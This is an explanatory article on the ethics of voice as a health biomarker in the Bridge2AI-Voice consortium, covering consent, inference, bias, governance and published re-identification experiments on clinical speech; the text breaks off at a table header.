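# Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon on the ethics of voice as a health biomarker in the Bridge2AI-Voice consortium

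## Voice as health data and Bélisle-Pipon's role in the consortium

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon is a bioethicist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, Canada, who studies the ethics of using voice as health data. He focuses on voice biomarkers, which are measurable features of voice or speech, alone or in combination, that researchers have validated as indicators of a health state. Since 2022 he has done this work in Bridge2AI-Voice, a consortium that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds to build a database of voice recordings linked to health information. He and his colleagues ask what people agree to when they give a recording, whether someone could trace it back to them, what else software could infer from it, and whether tools built from the recordings work equally well for all speakers.

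Doctors have always listened to their patients' voices, and researchers have experimented with measuring them for decades. Recording is quick, cheap and needle-free, and patients can do it at home. According to Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026), in *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, only recent advances in machine learning have made the analysis fast and precise enough for large-scale use.

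### From a recording to a health inference

Speaking takes breath, vibration of the vocal folds in the larynx, resonance in the throat, mouth and nose, and movement of the tongue and lips. More than 100 muscles take part, and the brain coordinates them while choosing the words. Illness affecting any part of this process can change how a person sounds.

Voice is the sound the vocal tract makes, and speech is the language that sound carries. *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026), the documentation of the consortium's dataset, gives the example of a stroke patient who struggles to articulate words but whose voice is normal. The consortium's phrase "voice as a biomarker" covers both voice and speech. The difference matters ethically because a held vowel contains no message, whereas people who talk freely can reveal personal details. Yael Bensoussan, the surgeon who leads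 the project, said in *Voice as a Biomarker of Diseases*, a CITI Program podcast episode, that some participants name their doctor, the date and their street number when asked about their day.

Bridge2AI-Voice collects voice data through 22 tasks, mostly in clinics with controlled background noise. The tasks include breathing, coughing, holding a vowel, gliding from a low pitch to a high one, reading a set passage, describing a picture, and answering an open question. Each suits a different kind of illness. A held vowel shows how the vocal folds vibrate, and a picture description gives some idea of how the speaker is thinking.

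Software then turns the recording into numbers, known as features. The simplest is pitch, which is around 200 cycles a second for a typical woman and 100 for a typical man. Another feature, jitter, measures how much the length of a cycle varies from one to the next. Vocal folds that vibrate 200 times a second take 5 milliseconds per cycle on average, but no voice is perfectly regular. If four successive cycles last 5.00, 5.05, 4.95 and 5.00 milliseconds, the differences between neighbours are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, with an average of 0.067. Dividing that by the mean cycle of 5 milliseconds gives a jitter of about 1.3 per cent. A steadier voice, with cycles of 5.00, 5.01, 4.99 and 5.00 milliseconds, has the same average pitch but a jitter of about 0.27 per cent.

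Other features belong to speech, such as speaking rate and variety of vocabulary. People with Parkinson's disease tend to speak more slowly and within a narrower range of pitch. In *Translating AI research into reality*, Salvi Cruz, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) report on an analysis of more than 4,000 recordings paired with brain scans, which Lampros Kourtis presented at the consortium's 2025 symposium. Jitter, articulation rate and variety of vocabulary were all associated with structural changes in brain regions involved in memory.

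Researchers can also give a model something closer to the whole sound instead of hand-picked measures. The consortium makes spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy over time, by cutting a recording into 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds and measuring 201 frequencies in each. Five seconds of a held vowel become roughly 100,000 numbers. A model may find patterns in these that no clinician has a name for, which is useful but makes its answers harder to explain.

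Developers next train the model on many recordings from people whose diagnoses clinicians have confirmed, adjusting it until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. They then test it on people whose recordings were not used in training. This separation is easy to break by accident. The consortium's dataset holds about 35 recordings per participant, and if some of a person's recordings end up in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the person rather than detecting the disease. For a new speaker, the finished model returns a label or score that indicates how closely the recording resembles those of people with the disease.

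A person's voice can resemble a patient's for reasons unrelated to disease. Bensoussan's group used the time people take to read a passage, about 10 seconds for a healthy reader and about 30 for someone with vocal cord paralysis. The model mistakenly placed one participant in the paralysis group. When the researchers listened, they heard a non-native English speaker struggling with the text. Recording conditions can also mislead a model. In *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) describe the worst case, in which a company records patients in a clinic and healthy people at home. A model can then separate the groups by the room and the microphone without learning anything about the disease.

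How far to trust a result therefore depends partly on whether anyone can explain why the illness would change the voice. Bensoussan sorts conditions on this basis. Laryngeal cancer changes the voice box, while Parkinson's disease and pneumonia affect speaking from elsewhere in the body. Some groups also claim to detect diabetes or high blood pressure, but she cannot hear any difference and says she is a little sceptical. A student once told her that he could work out from the consortium's data whether participants were married. Marital status inferred this way would be an example of voice-inferred information, which is a fact that someone derives from a recording of a speaker who never stated it.

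### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

The same model can be used for screening, diagnosis or monitoring. Screening looks for likely cases among people with no known illness and refers them for proper tests. Diagnosis establishes what is wrong with a particular patient, and monitoring follows a known patient over time.

Accuracy in one setting does not carry over to another. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of people with a disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those without it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, nine in ten of its alarms are right. If the same model screens 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 have the disease, it finds 90 of them but also flags 990 healthy people, so only about one alarm in twelve is right. Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it compares speakers with their own earlier recordings, and a speaker's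 accent or native language stays much the same from one recording to the next.

The consortium's participants came through specialist clinics, and only 263 of the 1,370 adults in the current release enrolled as controls. This mix is very different from the general public, so a model's good performance on these recordings does not show that it would work as a screening tool.

Clinical proof for voice biomarkers is generally scarce. In *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare*, Bélisle-Pipon, Toghranegar and Powell (2026) describe the gap between technical possibility and clinical proof as significant, and treat the link between jitter and heart failure as not yet shown. As of September 2026, Yuhan and colleagues found no product of this kind approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies are already selling the technology, however. Canary Speech has worked with Microsoft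 to put voice analysis into Dragon Copilot, software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. Much of what companies and researchers call a voice biomarker is still a candidate under the strict definition.

### Bridge2AI-Voice

Bensoussan is a laryngologist, a surgeon who treats the voice box, at the University of South Florida. She told Bandura and Fox-Smith, in *Building a Bridge2AI*, that with her eyes closed she can usually tell what disease a patient has, and the project grew out of asking whether software could do the same. Bridge2AI, an NIH programme, gave her the chance to find out. She recalls that its reviewers found voice a little unconventional compared with genetics and radiology.

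NIH had concluded that medical AI lacked good data more than it lacked algorithms. NIH Common Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the projects would produce datasets for others to use and would not pay for the development of AI models. The whole programme cost an estimated $130 million, according to Washington University School of Medicine, one of the 12 North American institutions that joined the voice project at the start. The voice project's share was $14 million, according to a partner company's press release listed in NIH Common Fund's *Early Press About the Program's Initial Awards*. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine leads the voice project with Bensoussan.

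The consortium chose five disease areas in which earlier research had tied changes in the voice to particular illnesses:

- voice disorders, such as laryngeal cancer and vocal fold paralysis, which alter the mass or tension of the vocal folds;
- neurological disorders, such as Parkinson's disease, stroke and ALS, which can slow, slur or flatten speech;
- mood and psychiatric disorders, where earlier studies link depression to a lower and more monotonous pitch and anxiety to a higher one, though often from small samples;
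- respiratory disorders, where coughs and breathing sounds matter as much as the voice;
- speech and developmental disorders in children, including autism and speech delay, an area with less research behind it, partly because recording children raises ethical concerns of its own.

PhysioNet (2025), which distributes the database, announced a first release of 12,523 recordings from 306 people in February 2025. The 2026 version holds 48,226 recordings, or 189.7 hours, from 1,370 adults at five sites in the United States and Canada. Only 23 of the adults completed the tasks in Spanish. The consortium publishes children's data separately. NIH regards this stage as finished and, in *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (2026), forecast a second stage to put the datasets to use, with awards in August 2027.

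### Why there was an ethics team from the start

NIH's May 2021 call for Bridge2AI proposals required every applicant to include six components, one of them an "Ethical and Trustworthy AI/ML Module" with its own research project. The module was meant to build a culture of ethical inquiry "rather than compliance". Applicants had to explain how the ethicists' findings would inform how they planned and ran the data collection, and NIH suggested topics such as open-ended consent and the protection of data that could identify people. At NIH's *Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (Bridge2AI) Town Hall* (2021), an official told potential applicants that ethical concerns mattered as much as scientific merit.

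There was also a practical reason. A team that gathers recordings before thinking about consent has to go back to the participants or do without their agreement. Vardit Ravitsky, the other leading ethicist on the project, raised a harder version of the problem with Bandura and Fox-Smith in 2022. Research of this kind may discover new ways of identifying people, so researchers might not be able to keep the promise of confidentiality they made at enrolment.

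Bélisle-Pipon is an assistant professor in health ethics and directs the alethics lab. His Simon Fraser University profile page, *Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon*, lists him as leading the ethics work of two Bridge2AI consortia from 2022 to 2026, the voice project and one that maps human cells. "Co-leading" is more exact, since Mah (2022), in *FHS assistant professor to co-develop ethics standards for innovative new AI initiative*, announced the post as one he shared with Ravitsky, and Bensoussan names both as the group's leaders. His lab also wrote the consortium's rules for collecting and sharing data, and he chairs the committee that decides who may use the data.

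Ravitsky was a professor at the Université de Montréal when the project began. She has since become president of The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. The center's *Bridge2AI* lists her as its principal investigator on the voice project from September 2023.

### The papers and his part in them

Most of the consortium's ethics papers have many authors. In biomedical journals, the first author has usually done most of the writing and the last has supervised. Bélisle-Pipon appears in both positions. He is first author of a 2023 commentary on synthetic data, listed on PhilArchive, and of the 2024 survey that The Hastings Center announced in *What Would Make Voice AI in Health Care Ethical and Trustworthy?* He is also first author of *Interactive Panel Summaries of the 2024 Voice AI Symposium* (Bélisle-Pipon, Anibal and colleagues, 2025), but that paper reports the panellists'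 opinions rather than his own.

Three studies deal with companies. In 2024, Evangelista and colleagues counted the start-ups. *Low Risk, High Happiness* (Gallois, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the ethical and legal practices that such firms declare, and *Voice is the New Blood* (Blatter, Gallois and colleagues, 2025) analysed the language of their websites. Bélisle-Pipon was the principal investigator of the literature review by Malo and colleagues. He advised on which articles to include and checked the coding scheme, while others screened and coded the articles.

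| Year | Paper | Kind of study | Material | His place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Synthetic data | Commentary | Argument, no new data | First of three |
| 2024 | Stakeholder views | Survey | Voice AI experts, clinicians, patients and others | First of six |
| 2024 | Evangelista and colleagues | Market mapping | 27 active companies | Second |
| 2025 | Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues | Panel summaries | Symposium discussions | First of more than 30 |
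| 2025 | Gallois and colleagues | Review of declared practices | Start-ups' public statements | Last |
| 2025 | Blatter and colleagues | Discourse analysis | Start-up websites | Fifth person named |
| 2026 | Malo and colleagues | Scoping review | 65 articles | Last of five |

### Studying a field from inside it

NIH funds both Bélisle-Pipon's research on voice and the database whose ethics he studies. He also co-authored the database. The arrangement is public, and he defends it on principle. A second profile at Simon Fraser University describes his embedded approach as "productive friction", a way of making developers deliberate while they can still change course.

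Membership in the consortium gives Bélisle-Pipon access to expertise and contacts. The consortium's experts helped choose the search terms for the literature review, and its annual symposium brings together clinicians, patients, regulators and company founders. Yuhan and colleagues, who also belong to the consortium, used its list of start-ups to approach 27 companies for interviews, and 11 agreed. Working inside the consortium also meant that Bélisle-Pipon's lab could write the rules before the recordings existed, rather than criticize a consent form afterwards as an outsider might.

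The drawback is harder to measure. Yuhan and colleagues are unusually frank about it in their study, to which Bélisle-Pipon did not contribute. They write that they came to the interviews already committed to standardised data, ethics review and open science, that this may have shaped what companies told them and how they understood it, and that their network probably selected for firms already on good terms with academic ethicists. The same caution applies to Bélisle-Pipon's work on companies. An ethicist from a publicly funded project that emphasises its careful sourcing has some reason to find fault with commercial sourcing, so his likely bias is not only in favour of the technology.

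An ethics team inside the consortium is much better placed to ask how to collect voices responsibly than to conclude that nobody should build such databases. Bensoussan sees persuading sceptics that voice is an important biomarker as part of the consortium's job. Bélisle-Pipon helps to run an international effort to write the field's definitions and protocols. In a 2026 editorial, he and his co-authors praised a collection that includes two of his own papers, and called one of them a "critical watchdog". None of this makes his findings wrong, and the ethicists had some standing of their own because NIH reviewed each project's ethics component separately and reserved the right to fund it separately.

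## The literature review: privacy, consent, inference and bias

The scoping review that Malo and colleagues published in February 2026 is the broadest of the consortium's ethics papers. A scoping review maps the literature on a subject without grading its quality. In December 2022 the team searched four databases (MEDLINE, Embase, Web of Science and IEEE) and screened 2,009 papers, of which 24 met their criteria. They found another 24 by following citations to and from those papers, and 17 more when they repeated the search in April 2024, for a total of 65.

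Of the 65 articles, 34 are themselves reviews, while only four are qualitative studies and three are surveys. Several articles that raise the same worry may be repeating one earlier source, so the number of mentions is poor evidence of how often a harm occurs. The databases mostly index peer-reviewed work, so the review includes little about what companies do. It covers literature only up to April 2024.

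Malo and colleagues sort the issues into two groups. Conventional issues, such as hackers stealing data from a badly protected server, take much the same form with other bodily data, like recordings of how people walk or move their eyes. Modality-specific issues take a distinct form because the data are voice or speech. The sorting is rough in places. The team lists incidental findings as modality-specific but notes that other kinds of data produce them too. They list Indigenous ownership of recordings as conventional, although they raise it because many Indigenous communities pass on their culture orally.

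### What a recording gives away

Malo and colleagues report that de-identification has proved harder for voice than for faces or irises. Engineers can protect an iris scan as a fairly stable template, but people never say a sentence exactly the same way twice, so methods built for templates do not transfer easily. Deleting the speaker's name leaves the voice itself, which researchers need. The review includes no measurements of how often re-identification succeeds.

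A recording can also outlast the circumstances in which the speaker agreed to it. For *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), researchers took recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease from a University of Pittsburgh collection more than 30 years old and labelled the emotions they heard. The speakers had consented to the original study, and codes replace their names. But the researchers call speech recordings "inherently identifiable" and acknowledge that the speakers cannot review or contest the new labels. Audience members at the consortium's 2024 symposium also worried that someone might use old recordings to clone the speakers' voices.

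Inference from voice is a separate problem because it can reveal private information about people whose identity is already known. The review relies heavily on Kröger, Lutz and Raschke (2020), who in *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* list age, personality, geographical origin, intoxication, health and socioeconomic status among the things that software can infer from speech. In *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022) cite one study that estimated speakers' ages with an average error of 4.7 years and others that detected intoxication with up to 91 per cent accuracy. They caution that such results come from particular groups of speakers, often in laboratories, and may not hold elsewhere. Inaccurate inferences can still harm speakers, since an employer who wrongly infers that an applicant was drunk does as much damage as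 one who infers it correctly.

Few people know how much a voice recording can reveal. Kröger's team showed 683 people in the United Kingdom a short video about voice analysis, then asked how much they had known beforehand. Only 18.7 per cent said they had been at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal information about health, and 42.5 per cent said they had never thought about inference from speech. Some probably overstated their awareness, since they answered after watching the video. The researchers conclude that consent to voice processing is often not truly informed, and that the law should treat inferences about a person as personal data.

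The survey was about everyday devices, and participants in a medical study are better informed. People who join Bridge2AI-Voice know that researchers will look for signs of illness, but they are less likely to expect a student to try to work out whether they are married. The risk also depends on the speaking task, so researchers who can answer their question with a held vowel have a good reason not to record free speech.

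### Consent when the microphone stays on

The consortium's recording tasks have a beginning and an end, but many researchers would like to record patients continuously in daily life, because symptoms come and go between appointments. This would also record the people around them. Malo and colleagues consider it unworkable to ask everyone within range for consent, and point out that asking could force patients to reveal their condition to people they would not otherwise tell.

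In a Utah study, *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data*, participants wear a microphone that records for as long as they are awake. Utah law requires the consent of only one party to a conversation, so the participant's agreement is enough. The researchers thought other people should still have the chance to avoid being recorded, so they tell participants to wear a badge announcing the recording. According to *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, 11 to 13 US states require everyone in a conversation to consent, and lawyers disagree on the exact number. The researchers in that study had to comply with California law, and they treated anyone who read the badge's warning and kept talking as having consented.

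A badge has the advantage of not naming an illness. Someone sitting across a table can see it, but a caller on speakerphone or a neighbour behind a thin wall can't. People who object also have to walk away from a friend or relative, so silence is weak evidence of agreement.

Participants cannot know in advance what they will want to keep private. Hurley, Sonig and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology*, interviewed 66 people, including 20 adolescent patients and 20 caregivers, about devices that continuously track behaviour. Interviewees worried that the devices would capture them using the toilet, bathing, having sex or talking about personal matters. One caregiver called constant collection "overkill", though the question covered location and facial movements as well as sound. A patient objected to audio in particular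 because he did not want to feel watched all the time.

An off switch helps only if the wearer remembers to use it in time. One suggestion in the reviewed literature is to make patients interact with the device now and then, to remind them that it is recording. Even with reminders, the device may record a threat or evidence of a crime, and researchers might then have to break confidentiality. Malo and colleagues also say the recordings could be used in divorce proceedings.

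Doctors now also record consultations continuously with AI scribes, note-writing software such as Dragon Copilot. At the consortium's 2025 symposium, Tarun Mehra of Microsoft described how scribes are turning into platforms that could also pick up signs of illness in the voice. Salvi Cruz and colleagues' summary of the event lists speakers' questions about consent for each use, later reuse of the recordings, and the unequal power of patients and health systems. It is hard to refuse a doctor whose help one needs, and a patient who agrees to a note-taking tool has not agreed to a depression screen or to the use of the recording to train another model.

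Speakers at the symposium called de-identification, synthetic data and audit trails "necessary but insufficient" for scribes. That seems right, because de-identification may hide who the patient is but does not settle whether the hospital was entitled to reuse the conversation. An audit trail reveals the reuse only after it has happened.

### Findings nobody was looking for

An incidental finding is a sign of illness that researchers find while studying something else. The usual practice is to ask participants at enrolment whether they would want to know, and to tell them about a finding when early treatment would help. Malo and colleagues think this is risky for voice because the clinical value of the results is uncertain. Participants might choose to be told about a disease without realising that the finding could be a false alarm.

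A model might flag possible dementia in a healthy volunteer who recorded a picture description as a control and who may only have been nervous. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (2024), a survey of software that analyses patients' language, warns that such systems can mistake pauses, repetitions and self-corrections caused by stress or speaking a second language for signs of cognitive decline. It describes false positives as especially harmful for progressive illnesses that doctors cannot treat. But withholding a result could deprive someone who is ill of the chance of an early diagnosis. Until researchers have clinically validated a tool, its output can justify offering a participant a standard test, but hardly telling them that they are ill.

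### Who is missing from the data

According to Malo and colleagues, "typical adult speakers", meaning adults who have no speech disorder and do not belong to a minority community, appear to be over-represented in voice databases. They also report that men are over-represented, but they cite a single study for this, which examined openly available speech collections in general and not medical ones. This is only a reason to check medical datasets for the same imbalance. At the 2025 symposium, panellists discussed 38 public voice repositories with significant gaps in demographic representation and in the information supplied about the recordings.

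The gaps are hard to find because voice recordings differ in so many ways. Two people of the same age, sex and ethnic origin may differ in dialect, first language, stage of disease or the quality of their microphone. Most datasets record which language participants spoke, but that is too coarse to show whether a model was trained on a particular regional accent. Malo and colleagues also encountered a belief that voice samples are free of bias, which may discourage developers from looking for gaps.

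People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, are missing for a different reason. Researchers often exclude them because including them takes extra methodological and ethical work, even though they could benefit greatly from voice and speech biomarkers. Participants in an ordinary study have to read a consent form, follow instructions and talk, all of which aphasia makes harder. Researchers sometimes also exclude people with cognitive impairment or acute psychiatric illness.

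Some people with Alzheimer's disease find speech tasks humiliating and become frustrated or angry. To include them, researchers must adapt the tasks and then show that the resulting recordings are comparable with the rest.

### Fairness against privacy

To check whether a model works worse for some groups, researchers need to link recordings to details such as each speaker's age, sex, ethnic origin and first language. Malo and colleagues warn that this linking could itself worsen discrimination. Each added detail also makes a participant easier to identify.

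In an imaginary dataset of 1,000 people, half are women. One in ten of the women is over 75, which makes 50, and only one of those 50 speaks Spanish at home. Anyone who knows she took part can find her record and her diagnosis. Her single result is also too little to estimate how well the model works for older Spanish-speaking women.

Recruiting 200 more women like her would make her harder to single out and the accuracy estimate meaningful. The conflict is therefore sharpest for small groups. But recruitment depends on trust. In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, the legal scholar Barbara Evans (2023) observes that consent itself can skew a dataset, because people who agree to share health data differ medically from those who refuse. Immigrants who fear that a leak could lead to deportation have more reason than most to refuse.

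Evans also notes that anonymising data can remove details, such as postcodes, that would help to expose bias. With voice data, software may be able to infer a speaker's age or first language from the recording even if those labels are deleted. Deleting them would then remove a project's check for bias while only partly protecting privacy, which favours keeping the labels and restricting who can see them.

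### Does voice need rules of its own?

Malo and colleagues reject exceptionalism, the view that voice data need an entirely new ethical framework. They see voice as partly new and partly similar to earlier biomarkers, and they argue for contextualism, which means adapting existing rules to the data's features and uses.

They take the position from a debate about genetics. The bioethicist Thomas Murray served on a US task force that began work in 1991 on genetic information and insurance. In *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?*, Murray recalls that the members set out to show how genetic information differed from other health information, but examined the arguments for its uniqueness one at a time and found none convincing. Their first recommendation was that nobody should lose health coverage because of information about their past, present or future health, genetic or otherwise.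 Murray later coined the term "genetic exceptionalism" for the view he was criticising.

The same reasoning works well for voice-inferred information. If a law barred insurers from using signs of depression in a customer's voice, an insurer could look for them in typing patterns or phone use instead. A ban on using inferred depression, whatever the source, would protect the customer better. A rule about warning bystanders, however, has to be specific to sound, because the problem is that a microphone can pick up anyone within earshot.

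Contextualism can also be so flexible that it rules out very little. Murray welcomed the term but preferred a more modest claim, that genetic information resembles other information in some ways and differs in others. He admitted that this did not sound profound, and added that bioethicists should pay attention to context in everything they study. Malo and colleagues call for adapted frameworks in general terms but do not draft one. Their survey of what 65 articles mention could not show that adapted rules would work, and they acknowledge that a scoping review gives limited support to claims about what ought to happen.

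The two camps may not be far apart in practice. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, a paper on the privacy of deceased patients, proposes special protection for any health data when the context requires it, and quotes contextualists who accept tailored policies for genetic tests. The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to justify special rules. Evans thinks anyone who wants such rules should state exactly what warrants them, which seems reasonable for voice.

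### Consent, duties and tribal authority

Two speakers at the 2024 symposium raised harder questions for contextualism, although neither was responding to the review, which came out later. Their remarks appear in the summary by Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, who had ChatGPT condense the transcripts and then edited the result. The summary is therefore not a reliable record of anyone's exact words, though the speakers are among the paper's authors. The views are the speakers' own, not Bélisle-Pipon's.

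Evans, who teaches law and engineering at the University of Florida, told the panel on trust that informed consent cannot protect privacy in the digital age. She wanted to shift the focus from individuals' rights to the duties of organisations that hold data, with stronger technical safeguards, strict contracts and active enforcement.

In her 2023 article, Evans argues that consent controls what a person hands over, but privacy also depends on what others can infer. If enough people similar to you join a study, its results can reveal facts about you even though you refused. Consent also relies on individuals to read the terms, which they rarely do. Evans cites a survey in which 97 per cent of Americans recalled agreeing to a company's privacy policy, but only 9 per cent said they had read the policies they agreed to. One Wi-Fi provider added a clause requiring 1,000 hours of cleaning toilets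 and clearing sewers, and people accepted it. In medicine, by contrast, doctors have long owed patients confidentiality whatever the patients have signed. HIPAA, the main US health privacy rule, provides 27 legal routes for reusing or sharing health data, and 22 of them need no consent.

Her argument is strongest for clinical care, where people who are ill and in pain will agree to almost anything. She accepts that consent can mean more in traditional research, where people can weigh whether to take part. Bridge2AI-Voice falls between the two, since it is research but recruits many of its participants in specialist clinics. Her argument fits AI scribes much better, because they bring software vendors into the consultation, and those vendors do not owe patients the same duties as a doctor.

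Duties protect people only if someone enforces them, and they do not give people a way to refuse. Evans herself regards consent as a mark of respect for patients, and a voice project could reasonably both ask for permission and accept strict duties.

Contextualism can accommodate most of this. Medical confidentiality is an existing framework, far older than asking consent to use data, and extending it to software vendors would be the kind of adaptation that Malo and colleagues recommend. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* similarly looks beyond individual consent for genetic data without discarding it. But accepting Evans's argument would change the priorities, because plainer consent forms, which several of the reviewed articles call for, do not help people whose secrets are revealed through other people's data.

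Joseph Yracheta directs the Native BioData Consortium, an Indigenous-led research institute and data repository on the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation in South Dakota, under the tribe's legal jurisdiction. At the symposium he described a system in which both individuals and the tribe control data. He stressed that tribes are legally recognised entities with treaty rights under US law, and that universities and federal funders choose to ignore this. Slides by Yracheta list a data sovereignty and research governance plan that the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe adopted or prepared in May 2023.

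Part of Evans's argument fits easily with contextualism. He mentions that research on members of a small tribe can support stigmatising conclusions about the whole tribe, which is a good reason to seek permission from the community as well as the individual. Speakers at the 2025 symposium endorsed the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which include collective benefit and authority to control. A voice project could add tribal approval to its existing ethics review, which a contextualist would call an adaptation.

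Yracheta's claim goes further because it concerns who has the right to decide. A contextualist ethicist studies the data and their uses and recommends suitable rules. If the tribe has legal authority, it can reject even suitable rules or refuse to take part. A member may also want to contribute a recording when the tribe forbids it, and contextualism offers no way to settle that dispute. Malo and colleagues mention Indigenous rights over voice as cultural heritage only briefly, under data ownership, and cite one paper.

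Exercising authority over data also takes money. Buffalo's Fire reports that a $7 million NIH grant ended when the agency halted COVID-19 research. The Native BioData Consortium was the main recipient of the grant, which was for a repository where tribes could store and share genetic data on their own terms. Five South Dakota tribes have asked Congress to restore the grant.

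## Experiments on re-identification and unequal accuracy

According to the literature review, voices are hard to de-identify and some groups of speakers are missing from the data, but the review did not measure how much harm either problem does. Speech engineers and neurologists have measured the first problem in some detail, in experiments that Bélisle-Pipon did not co-author. Many of these experiments use recordings of volunteers or celebrities, so their results apply only roughly to patients.

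### How an attack works

An attacker needs two sets of recordings, one without names, such as a shared medical dataset, and one with names, such as interviews on YouTube. A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and different embeddings for recordings of different people. The attacker compares the unknown speaker's embedding with those of the named speakers and accepts a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

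The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the attacker wrongly accepts. A stricter threshold lowers it, but the attacker then misses more true matches. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate equals the share of true matches missed. Zero means perfect recognition, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

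Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches in a large pool. Suppose, for example, that the rate is 1 per cent, the attacker always accepts the true match, and the person is somewhere in a pool of 1,000 named people. The other 999 produce about 10 false matches, so an accepted match is right only about 9 per cent of the time. If the dataset also gives the person's age, sex and clinic, and this cuts the pool to 50, the other 49 produce half a false match on average. An accepted match is then right about 67 per cent of the time, even though the model has not improved.

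An equal error rate of one per cent is realistic for unaltered speech. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) cite a study of more than 3,800 people with speech and voice disorders in which it averaged 0.89 per cent.

### Attacks on clinical recordings

An early test on patients came from the Mayo Clinic. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who has only the sound of the recordings. They first used interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities to test how the size of the search affects false matches. At 100,000 comparisons, the number needed to compare 100 unknown speakers with 1,000 named ones, they got 2 false matches for every 100 true ones. At 6 million comparisons they got 141 for every 100, so most accepted matches were wrong.

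They then used clinical recordings of 941 people to test whether the speaking task matters. When they compared recordings of different tasks, repeated sentences produced about 0.5 false matches per true match, while held vowels produced 98.5. When they compared held vowels with other held vowels, the rate fell to 0.39. An attacker can therefore identify a speaker from a held vowel if they have another one from the same person to compare it with.

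Wiepert and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification in practice appears small. This conclusion applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the participants and has to search a large pool, and it is based on a recognition model that is now several years old.

Muller's group reran the method in 2026 on a harder case. Their collection contains 61 speech datasets for research on dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by neurological damage, and four of them each cover a single patient. They tested three of these patients against a pool of about 2,300 speakers. Between 2 and 14 per cent of the accepted matches were correct for two of the patients, compared with 82 per cent for the third. Because the higher figure comes from only one patient, nobody can tell whether the voice, the illness or the microphone caused it.

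When the attacker already knew whom to compare, nearly every accepted match was correct. Muller and colleagues point out that an ordinary description of a dataset can narrow the search to that degree. If it names the country, the illness, the hospital and the date of the agreement, anyone with access to the hospital's patient list can identify the patient without hearing the recording. Muller and colleagues removed most of these details from their own paper.

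### What anonymisation software achieves

Anonymisation software keeps the words of a recording and replaces the voice. Testers usually assume that an attacker has the same software and trains a recognition model on speech it has altered.

Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, asked whether averages hide people who are especially easy to recognise. They took 4,949 volunteers who had read sentences aloud for a public collection and compared each with pools of 21 to 22,024 named speakers. They tested 18 combinations of two anonymisers, three recognition models and three amounts of speech. The attacker almost never found most speakers when it had one utterance per person, but found most of them in all 55 attempts when it had five.

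The speakers who were easiest to link were rarely the same from one set-up to the next. Only five were among the easiest in all 18 set-ups, and 166 were among the hardest in all 18, but 86.9 per cent were among the easiest at least once. More than five people were at risk, given how well the attacks worked with five utterances. Because the easiest targets varied, a project cannot protect its participants by leaving out a few recognisable voices, or tell people at enrolment how recognisable they will be. Bridge2AI-Voice files about 35 recordings per participant under one pseudonym, so anyone who obtained the audio would have plenty of speech to use in an attack.

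A good privacy score may also just reflect a weak attacker. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two anonymisers against recognition models from the 2024 and 2026 rounds of a voice-privacy competition. The newer model cut the equal error rate from 30 to 14 per cent for one anonymiser and from 34 to 21 per cent for the other, although the anonymisers themselves had not changed. A dataset that passes its privacy test at release may therefore fail a few years later, after others have downloaded copies.

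Their own remedy is to add faint noise to the named recordings that an attacker would use for comparison. This raised the equal error rate to about 45 per cent. People would have to add the noise before posting their recordings, so the remedy does not protect videos already online.

Anonymisation can also remove the signs of illness. In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on 14 clinical tasks in five languages. They required an equal error rate of at least 20 per cent and a loss of less than three percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. The best single method met both requirements on 8 tasks. A software agent that chose and adjusted the method for each task met them on all 14, with an average equal error rate of 34 per cent for a well-informed attacker.

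Anonymisation harmed the detection of voice disorders most. One method, which transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read it out, reduced detection almost to chance. Altering the voice did less harm to tasks on mental health and dementia, possibly because some of the signs lie in word choice and pauses. Voice disorders are one of Bridge2AI-Voice's main disease areas, so the consortium could not simply apply the strongest anonymiser to everything. The 20 per cent target is also modest, given how far Panariello's figures fell when the attacker improved.

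### When the attacker knows more than the voice

Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, measured what happens when the pool shrinks, as in the illustration above. They used anonymised recordings of English-speaking volunteers and assigned each speaker a made-up home based on census figures for Rutland, a small English county. The attacker tried to single someone out by finding a combination of voice and location that fits exactly one person in the dataset.

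A voice test will fairly often single out exactly one person by chance. If there are *n* people and each passes the test with probability 1/*n*, the chance that exactly one passes is (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), or about 0.37 in a large pool. Only the excess over this figure is due to the voice. The table gives results for a well-informed attacker, with 12,800 speakers and one utterance from each.

| What the attacker knows besides the voice | Average pool | Expected by luck | Observed |
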